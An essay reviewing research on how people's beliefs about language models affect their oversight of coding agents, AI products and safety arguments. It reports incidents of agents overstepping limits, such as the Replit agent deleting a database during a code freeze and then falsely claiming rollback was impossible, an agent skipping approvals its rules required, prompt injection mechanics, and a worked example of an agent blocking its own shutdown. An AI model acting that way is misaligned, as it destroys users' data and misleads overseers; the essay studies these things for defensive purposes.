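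The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People seldom seem to interrupt because they fear damage. Similarly, 65% of Wu and colleagues' respondents had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

Giving an agent more freedom isn't necessarily a sign of ignorance. For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 sessions and rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. A typical prompt from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. The rating depended partly on what users asked the agent to verify, so good supervision itself raised the rating. The rating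 also measured knowledge of the task, not of language models. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert even if she thought the agent looked up its code in a database.

Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips the prompts.

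A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of all requests. Measuring whether users pay attention requires inserting a request they should refuse.

Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

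Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making that checker the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers also weren't risking their own code. A developer whose company's database was at stake might check commands more carefully, though she also wouldn't feel that someone was grading her. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

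Developers sometimes reverse an agent's actions after approving them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final version that developers saved to the project. Developers evidently discard or replace much of the code they let an agent write, but they can't undo some other actions, such as sending a password somewhere.

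### Where reviewers look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. They had 32 practitioners each review four short Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some pieces as the work of an invented AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a piece with the label, and others saw the same piece without it.

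Participants looked at the labelled code for longer. They spent about five seconds more on a six-line piece that usually took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds more on a more complicated 25-line piece, an increase of 60%. Since the code was the same, the label must have caused the difference. This is rare causal evidence that what people believe about code affects how they supervise it.

It's less clear whether the extra time improved the reviews. Khojah and colleagues also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses, because short jumps suggest close reading. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the jumps were as long as before. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code, which could account for part of the extra time. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers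 didn't score how many of them participants found.

This experiment concerned participants' beliefs about who wrote the code, and they had to rely on their own ideas of what an AI author is like. Twelve of the 32 said they had looked for different things in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One participant, a game developer, said strangely complicated code from a person probably has a reason behind it, while the same code from an AI just looks strange.

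A reviewer who expects an AI to get the logic right may spend her time on variable names and approve a function that returns the wrong answer. But Khojah and colleagues found no consistent difference in eye movements between the 12 and the others, so the evidence here again comes from what people said.

### Fatigue, deadlines and unreadable prompts

Developers may neglect checks for reasons unrelated to what they believe about models. Checking is slow, and *Waypoint* (2026) cites a study in which it took up 22.4% of programmers' session time. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of permission prompts per session. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval.

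Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without thinking after seeing too many of them, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment looks like a clear case of it. Deadlines have a similar effect. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said they had three hours to deliver something, so they tested the code and shipped it without reading any of it. Another said they approve requests without much thought when rushed. Neither suggested that the agent didn't need checking. Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

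The design of permission prompts also makes them hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while file changes and whole plans get more informative displays. People seem to respond to the difference. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan just because they want something done differently, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of caution. Still, the same people, with the same beliefs about the model, respond very differently to the two kinds of display.

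This makes a strong case that fatigue, time and design explain most of the lax checking, but they don't explain all of it. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before 50 prompts could have tired them.

The same problem appeared in a smaller experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which took about 15 minutes. Some allowed or denied each action individually, some let the assistant ask only when it was unsure, and some wrote standing rules first. Salerno and colleagues report that the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and that in most cases of overreach a person had explicitly approved the action. People who wrote rules mostly chose to have the assistant ask them, so they still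 decided when the action came up, which was when people were likely to say yes.

Eighteen decisions are probably too few to exhaust participants. They may not have cared much about an imaginary inbox, or they may have found the descriptions hard to judge. They may also have assumed that an assistant asks to do only what it has good reason to do, which would be a belief about the system. Developers who have approved thousands of harmless requests at work could bring the same assumption to a test, which would make it hard to separate long-term habit from belief.

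Developers' beliefs about an agent probably influence what they check more than how much they check. Fatigue and deadlines explain why a developer checks less, but not which checks she drops. With ten minutes to review an hour of an agent's work, she might run the tests, read the plan, compare two agents' answers or look through the list of commands. She will probably choose the check she thinks will reveal the most, which depends on what she believes about the agent. The developer who wrote everything down because LLMs forget and the reviewers who skipped the logic because they expected it to be right were acting on such beliefs.

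None of these studies measured both what developers believe about how agents work and how the same developers supervise them. Researchers would need to ask developers how an agent works and then watch them use one. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a way to observe developers by labeling videos of their work and measuring the time they spend following an agent's actions separately from the time they spend reviewing its output.

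### What would make developers delegate more

Wu and colleagues asked respondents what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into overlapping categories. Most (66%) wanted more reliable agents, 35% wanted to see what an agent does and why, 34% wanted firmer limits such as permissions and protection for sensitive data, and 19% wanted to be able to undo mistakes. One respondent summed up the last three as autonomy that is "bounded, observable and reversible", and 59% of the answers mentioned at least one of these three.

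In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 56.1% wanted finer control over what it may use. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

Limits and undo buttons appeal partly because they work even if the developer is wrong about the model. An agent running in an isolated copy of a project, for example, can't delete the original. But this holds only for limits that software enforces. Half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (50.5%) said they constrain agents in advance, through configuration or through instruction files such as skills. Configuration can block an action outright, while instruction files are only advisory.

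Shukla and colleagues ran a test that shows the difference. They gave Claude Code an instruction file with the preferences of a cautious developer and had it do two short programming tasks, which involved 11 file changes. Another model judged that the file's rules required the developer's approval for four of these changes. Claude Code asked about two of them and made the other two without asking. Their own agent, which has separate software to decide when to ask, stopped for all four and for two others that didn't need approval. This is a tiny test by the makers of a competing tool. But a developer with the program belief who had written those rules would have expected the agent to ask about all four changes, and would have had no reason to look for the two it made without asking.

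## Deployment decisions: product teams, incidents and official guidance

When a team builds a product on a language model, the team's mistakes can affect everyone who uses the product, whereas a developer who misjudges her own coding agent mostly puts her own project at risk. The team writes the prompt, chooses which tools the model can call and decides when to release the product, and a wrong belief about models could influence any of these choices.

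### Prompts compared with code

Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, describe Peter, an imaginary developer making a travel chatbot. His Python code adds the customer's details from a database to a string that starts "You are a friendly and helpful travel agent". It then sends this text to a model through OpenAI's API and shows the customer the reply. They call the string an embedded prompt because it sits inside a program and takes different inputs each time.

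A prompt embedded in a program resembles a function in ordinary code, since it takes inputs, returns outputs and does a particular job for the rest of the program. *PromptPex* (2025), which presents a tool for testing prompts, points out that, unlike ordinary code, a prompt can produce different outputs from the same input, and small edits to it have unpredictable effects. If a developer adds "keep replies short" to a chatbot's prompt, for example, the chatbot might also stop mentioning cancellation fees.

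Developers can also leave more unsaid in a prompt than in a function, which does only what its code spells out. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to correct the grammar in an email without having to add that the reply should be in the same language. Other requirements seem just as obvious but do need stating, and a developer may learn which ones only when the output is wrong.

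Researchers noticed early that building products with language models resembles ordinary software engineering. *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023) described teams moving through exploration, implementation, evaluation and release. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024) found that people who write embedded prompts also deal with requirements, design, debugging and testing. For their newer study, Liang and colleagues interviewed 16 developers, watched 8 at work and surveyed 50, then listed 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt. The 72 tools they examined left 16 of these needs unmet, including four of the most important. Most developers found the information they needed by hand, even where a tool could have helped.

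A developer can treat a prompt as part of a program without holding the program belief. She can keep every version and have a colleague review each change without expecting the model to follow the prompt exactly. Some developers would benefit from more of these habits. *From Requirements to Code* (2025), an interview study of developers who use LLMs to write code, found that participants don't see their prompts as something to document, store or review.

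### Testing when the output varies

Ordinary testing habits carry over less well. A typical test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for agents because their output varies. A single pass or failure may be a fluke, so the tester has to measure how often the agent passes.

The table shows the chance that an agent passes every time, if each run is independent.

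| Agent's true success rate | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 1% |

An agent that fails one time in five will still pass five tests in a row about a third of the time. A developer with the program belief would see no reason to rerun a test that passed.

Some builders seem to have learned about this variation from their tests. One quoted in *Testing the Untestable* (2025) said unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, were "not effective for LLM features" because the same input could give different outputs. Another called automated testing "a bit unreliable" for the same reason. They may have started with the program belief, or may just have used the kind of test they knew.

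Many teams judge their products by reading the output. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build LLM products, mostly on other companies' models. The interviewees' methods included "vibe checks", or trying the product and seeing whether the answers seem right. The researchers defend this as a necessary adaptation to the way models behave. They have a point, because one kind of product in the study needed maths stories that would interest a child, and software can't easily judge that.

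But reading a few answers is a poor way to find rare failures. If 1 answer in 100 is seriously wrong, someone who reads 30 answers has a 74% chance of seeing no serious mistake. Another kind of product in the study, a chatbot for employees' questions, has to handle hundreds of thousands of queries. At the same error rate, 200,000 queries would produce 2,000 seriously wrong answers.

Van der Maden and colleagues mainly found that teams often collected evidence of failures but couldn't use it to improve the product. They couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval software or the model was at fault. If Peter's chatbot offers a hotel in the wrong city, for example, the customer's record may not have reached the prompt, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the model may have sampled an unlikely answer. Peter can narrow this down by saving the exact text his program sent and running it 20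 times. If the city is missing from the text, the fault is in his code. If it is there and only one answer in 20 is wrong, the best explanation is that the model sampled an unlikely answer.

Large companies have had trouble with evaluation too. Van der Maden and colleagues summarise an earlier study of Microsoft teams, in which only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Many had no effective way "beyond basic health checks" to evaluate models whose output varies.

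*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the tests in AI agent projects and found that most were conventional. Projects were much less systematic about testing whether an agent oversteps its limits or whether outside text can mislead it. One project tests that its software always adds system, file and user text to the prompt in the same order. This test is useful, but it passes regardless of what the model does with the text.

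Even the conventional testing has large gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined tests of the harness, the ordinary software that passes text to a model and carries out the actions the model proposes. On average, the tests ran less than half the lines of code and followed less than 40% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. These gaps matter because a team can enforce rules in the harness that it can only request in a prompt.

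These gaps are hard to blame on wrong beliefs about models, because the program belief is true of the harness. The teams may have been in a hurry, and plenty of ordinary software also has too few tests. A team that expects the model to always request a valid action might not think to test what happens when it requests an impossible one, but this explanation is a guess.

### How much teams let agents do

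Teams with agents already in use have tended to keep them under close control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on 20 interviews and a survey covering 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Some teams released an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and people can watch more closely.

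Pan and colleagues conclude that these organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control. Someone who knows that a model's output varies would make such choices, but so would someone who has no theory and has seen an agent fail. The sample also leaves out projects that never reached users, so it would miss a team that trusted its agent too much and had to abandon the project. The researchers collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents have improved considerably since, so teams may now allow them more steps.

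Developers often keep using an old version of a software component because a new one might break their product. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed do the same with models, and this has served them well. Their prompts and tests depend on how a particular model behaves, so a newer model may break the product even if it is better in general.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs software. The commentary *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he had spent nine days on the app, which was for a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had written directions to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered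 more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run unauthorised commands and had "panicked". It told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit began automatically separating development databases, which developers use while building an app, from production databases, which hold the real data. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking changes to it.

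Lemkin's beliefs are on record only in comments he made after the deletion. He wrote that he understood Replit was a tool with flaws, but asked how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". He had apparently expected it to follow orders. This fits the program belief, but someone who thought of the agent as an employee would also expect obedience, and Lemkin's later remark that AIs "lie" fits the employee view better.

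The commentary on the case warns that "vibe coders", who build software by telling an agent what they want, may overestimate or misunderstand what agents can do. That is an inference, since Lemkin didn't explain how he thought the agent worked. He may have misunderstood the product instead. Software can enforce a code freeze by locking a project, and a user could reasonably expect a development platform to do so. Replit's promise of a planning-only mode suggests that this freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent's statement that it "panicked" doesn't establish what happened, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be as unreliable as the one Lindsey and colleagues got about addition.

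Lemkin told Fortune that even with a better understanding of AI, "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged what the agent told him afterwards. He may be too pessimistic. Someone who knew that agents don't always follow instructions might have kept a separate copy of the data, or used invented contacts until the app was finished. Keeping the real contacts in a separate database would have protected them whatever he believed. The rollback recovered them, although the agent had told him it couldn't.

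Backups don't protect data from an agent that can delete them too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder who posts as lifeof_jer describes a later case in which a coding agent deleted his company's production database and all its volume-level backups, which are copies of the storage the database runs on, with a single request to the hosting provider that took nine seconds. This is only the founder's account, and he blames failures at two vendors.

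### A lawyer's "super search engine"

Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, testified under oath that he had "falsely assumed" ChatGPT "was like a super search engine". His client, Roberto Mata, had sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Schwartz usually worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT for the first time.

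In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), quotes some of Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that Mata still had time to sue. He then asked for supporting case law, and later typed "show me more cases". This request is safe with a legal database, which stops when it runs out of matching cases, but a language model can keep producing text that looks like a case. ChatGPT invented several cases this way.

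Schwartz looked for the full text of one of ChatGPT's cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. When Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find the cases either, he thought that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He had believed ChatGPT had greater reach than standard databases, according to a press report that Washington Courts reproduces. Someone who believes this might not see a case's absence from other databases as a warning sign. He had also found two of ChatGPT's cases in the firm's research service, which could have reassured him.

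Schwartz gave this account while facing sanctions, so he had a reason to present the episode as an honest mistake. Castel didn't reject his explanation of why he first turned to ChatGPT. But Schwartz claimed that until early May 2023, two months after the first filing, he couldn't imagine that ChatGPT had made up several cases. Castel called this "highly dubious". By then, Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, had failed to find *Varghese*, and had understood that the court couldn't find the cases. Castel concluded that Schwartz had consciously avoided confirming that two of them didn't exist.

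Schwartz also gave two accounts of how he reacted when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and it said yes. In May, he said the answer had misled him. In June, he said it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. The belief that ChatGPT looks up its answers therefore explains the first filing well but explains his later actions poorly.

A more accurate understanding of ChatGPT would probably have prevented the first filing, since Schwartz said he would never have submitted the cases if he had known that ChatGPT could invent them. But his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cited cases because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. His mistake didn't come from a belief about language models. If the firm had required someone to open every cited case in a legal database before filing, it would have caught the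 fakes regardless of what either man believed about ChatGPT.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. He noted that the matter would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. The firm arranged training on AI, which might correct a mistaken belief, and expanded its research subscription, which makes cases easier to check.

### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

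Specialists can be misled by what they know about other systems. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned about this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. Prompt injection happens when a system gives a model text from an outside source, such as an email, and the model acts on that text as if it were an instruction. SQL injection is an older weakness in which a database treats outside data as part of a command. David C has noticed that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume the two are much the same. This is one expert's impression from conversations, and he gives no figures.

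Developers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries. For example, to find a customer by surname, a shop's website sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database compares whatever text it receives for the gap with its stored surnames, and never interprets that text as a command.

A model receives instructions and data together, with no such gap between them. If a product summarises customers' emails, the developer's instructions and the email enter the context window as one sequence of tokens, any of which can affect the probabilities of what comes next. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and can train a model to prioritise the instructions. David C accepts that such methods reduce the risk. But they work by making some responses less likely, as any instruction in a prompt does, so they can't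 guarantee a boundary as a database can.

David C explains this by writing that a model is "simply predicting the most likely next token", which sounds like the autocomplete belief, but his advice doesn't depend on that belief. A human assistant who opens letters from strangers also receives information and requests through the same channel, and a stranger may be able to fool him. A designer who holds the reasoner belief could reach the same conclusions by asking what she would let that assistant do unsupervised.

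David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning software that an outsider can get to do things the outsider isn't allowed to do. Designers should therefore plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call, and use ordinary software to limit what those tools can do.

David C recommends that a system working on someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. While reading a stranger's message, the email product could then write a summary but couldn't issue a refund or open other customers' records. He also advises teams to log what the model reads, writes and does, and to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether. If the remaining risk is too high, the team may need to do the job without an LLM.

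A team also can't count on a model to avoid actions that it describes as harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated security tests, even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

Access limits work whatever users believe, but a designer has to choose to add them, and her beliefs about models may affect that choice. If she thinks prompt injection is like SQL injection, she may look for a complete fix, install a filter and then give the system wide access to company data. If she expects an injection to succeed occasionally, she has a reason to restrict access from the start. The NCSC's warning about this harm is a prediction. It doesn't identify any product that someone designed badly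 because of the SQL comparison.

David C bases that prediction on the history of SQL injection. These attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after researchers first described the weakness, and are now rare because developers have better methods and safer default settings. A developer who uses those defaults is protected even if she has never heard of SQL injection. Replit's separate databases can likewise protect users who still think an agent will obey a code freeze, but the company began separating them automatically only after its agent had deleted Lemkin's data.

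## AI researchers' beliefs and their response to safety arguments

David C's advice is about systems that companies already sell. Some AI researchers worry more about future systems, which might pursue goals their developers never intended and be very hard to stop. Many of their colleagues are unconvinced by the arguments for this concern. If beliefs about how AI works affect how people respond to these arguments, the effect should show up among people who know the technology well and still disagree.

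### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large conference, and 111 responded. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

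Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short, randomly chosen passage, and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews. The table gives the first ratings, with the share who agreed and the average for each profession.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
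|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
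| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people who think future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to think that humans can always turn them off and that the risks are overstated, and they tend to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

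These are tendencies, and many respondents don't fully fit either camp. Since 43% said the risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% said both. That combination is reasonable, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

The clusters also don't match the four common beliefs about language models. Field asked about future AI in general, not about how present-day models produce their answers. One respondent did give a reason about current models, writing that LLMs are "non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs". These two may not disagree, since LLMs could be harmless and some later kind of AI dangerous.

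Some scepticism probably comes from forecasts rather than from a theory of how models work. Only 27% of respondents in Field's survey, published in 2025, thought existing methods could produce AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to worry about turning it off. AI has advanced considerably since then, so fewer researchers might now say that AGI is too far away to worry about.

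### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field also asked how well respondents knew terms from safety research. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Another was *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people.

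An invented example shows how instrumental convergence is supposed to work. An agent has a week to finish a long calculation, and its operator plans to switch it off on the third day. The agent has a 20% chance of finishing if it leaves the shutdown in place and a 90% chance if it blocks the shutdown. An agent that always takes the option with the better chance of success will block the shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or want power. This is true whether the calculation is for a new medicine or for next month's sales forecast.

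The designers could instead subtract 0.8 from the score for blocking a shutdown. Blocking it would then score 0.1 and allowing it would score 0.2, so the agent would allow it. Much of the disagreement is about whether designers could make such a penalty work reliably in a system that learns its own strategies in training.

Field mistakenly writes in the paper's abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. About 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Similarly, 23% knew scalable oversight well or fairly well.

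People who knew these terms were less likely to hold the tool view. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those who knew instrumental convergence to the same degree, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that unfamiliarity and lack of concern are strongly linked, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

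Field suggests that some scepticism stems more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some people, but the survey can't rule out the reverse. Researchers who find the arguments silly, or who think AGI is more than a century away, may not read the papers and so never learn the vocabulary.

Recruitment also explains part of the link. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. People join a fellowship like that because they are concerned about the risks, and they learn the terms there. The group was also very small, almost certainly seven people, since every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number divided by seven. Their average of 1.29 on the off-switch statement is so low that none of them can have agreed with it.

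The group that knew scalable oversight had between 20 and 26 members, so the 15% who trusted the off switch were three or four people. If all seven safety researchers were in this group, leaving them out would raise the 15% to between 21% and 23%. The gap from the other respondents would shrink from 26 percentage points to about 19, and the comparison would depend on a group of fewer than 20 people.

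About 37% of respondents knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. At least 14% therefore accepted something close to the argument's conclusion without knowing its name.

### Five minutes of reading and an hour's conversation

Only the readings in Field's survey could have shown cause and effect. One group read a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another read an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies, and a third read a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. For comparison, a fourth group read a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor threats to human existence.

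After reading the texts, respondents were slightly more concerned, but the changes were not statistically significant. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. Even Aschenbrenner's scenario and the WIRED article got similar reactions. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The sample size could also explain this. Only 87 people continued to the last part of the survey after the reading, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the experiment would probably miss an average shift of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which would be a respectable result for five minutes of reading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether good arguments change experts' minds. It provides even less about beliefs on how language models work, because Field's second set of ratings covered the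 same nine statements, none of which is on that subject.

The comments Field prints from people who disliked the readings are mostly about evidence. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and two others objected to extrapolating from past trends. These objections don't depend on any particular theory of how language models work.

Longer conversations may have more effect. For the project *Interviews*, Vael Gates talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS and another large conference, which avoids some of the problems of opt-in surveys. Each interviewee heard the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous.

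At some point in the conversation, 55 interviewees called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 16 said both. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and some people may have overstated the effect out of politeness to an interviewer who had taken an interest in them. Still, an interviewer can answer each person's own objections, which a magazine article can't do.

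Of the 55 interviewees who called the argument valid, 30 had not heard of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. Those who had heard of it were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Unfamiliarity with the field therefore seems to explain little of the scepticism, at least among researchers who have just had the argument explained to them.

Several of the interviewees' objections depended on how they thought AI systems work. Gates also put the instrumental convergence argument to them, and a common reply was that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that led to such behaviour. This reply will convince someone who thinks developers write down a model's aims, like a setting in a program, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks developers reward certain outputs and then have to find out what the model has learned. The first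 view is the program belief applied to goals, and it's the clearest example in these studies of a belief about mechanism that could change how someone responds to a safety argument. Nobody tested whether it does, and some of the people who gave this reply may have meant only that designers would be careful.

Other common replies were that people would test systems before releasing them and that researchers would solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work. These are predictions about institutions, and someone who understands tokens and sampling well can still be too optimistic or too pessimistic about how companies will behave.

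### Understanding language and expecting catastrophe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports a survey completed by 480 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that a language model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Thirty-six percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war.

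If denying that models understand made people dismiss the danger, belief in understanding should correlate with fear of catastrophe. In the survey, it correlated much less with that fear than with the view that recent research has moved us towards AGI (0.42). The correlation with fear of catastrophe is at most 0.28, because it isn't among the 20 strongest between different sections of the survey, and the weakest of those is 0.28.

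Women were less likely than men to say that models can understand language (37% against 58%), but more likely than respondents overall to think a catastrophe plausible (46% against 36%). In an analysis of which answers tended to occur together, fear of catastrophe appeared alongside the views that much NLP research is scientifically dubious and that the field will do harm in future. This grouping explained only 5.2% of the variation, so it doesn't describe a large faction. It is still consistent with a coherent position, the view that a system that understands nothing would be dangerous in charge of anything important.

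The survey's respondents decided for themselves what "understand" meant, so the 51% doesn't measure the reasoner belief. More than a third of them had heard about the survey on Twitter, and all of them answered before ChatGPT existed, so the results are out of date as evidence of what researchers believe now. They still show that "it doesn't understand" and "it isn't dangerous" are separate opinions, and that many experts hold one without the other.

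*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger survey, which 4,260 AI researchers answered in the summer of 2024. The survey covered their worries but not their understanding. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

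This result need not contradict the 77% in Field's survey, because the questions differ. A doctor whose greatest worry is heart disease can still think that someone should study pandemics. The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. Including the answers they categorized separately under alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified safety fears, and human disempowerment would raise it to as much as 12%. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and fewer than one in ten of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part.

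A few answers include a view of what AI is. One person wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." Another was most worried that people fail to recognise current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods". These two researchers seem to have a similar view of the technology, yet one was unworried and the other thought the public's ignorance of it was the main problem. Researchers' worries were more clearly related to their expectations about the future. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% of those who didn't.

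### From "it only predicts text" to "it can't be dangerous"

Sceptics sometimes argue that a language model can't be dangerous because it only predicts text. That is a fair description of how a bare model produces its output, but the argument also assumes that text does nothing until a person acts on it. This assumption is false of agents, because the surrounding software runs the commands the model produces, including ones that delete files.

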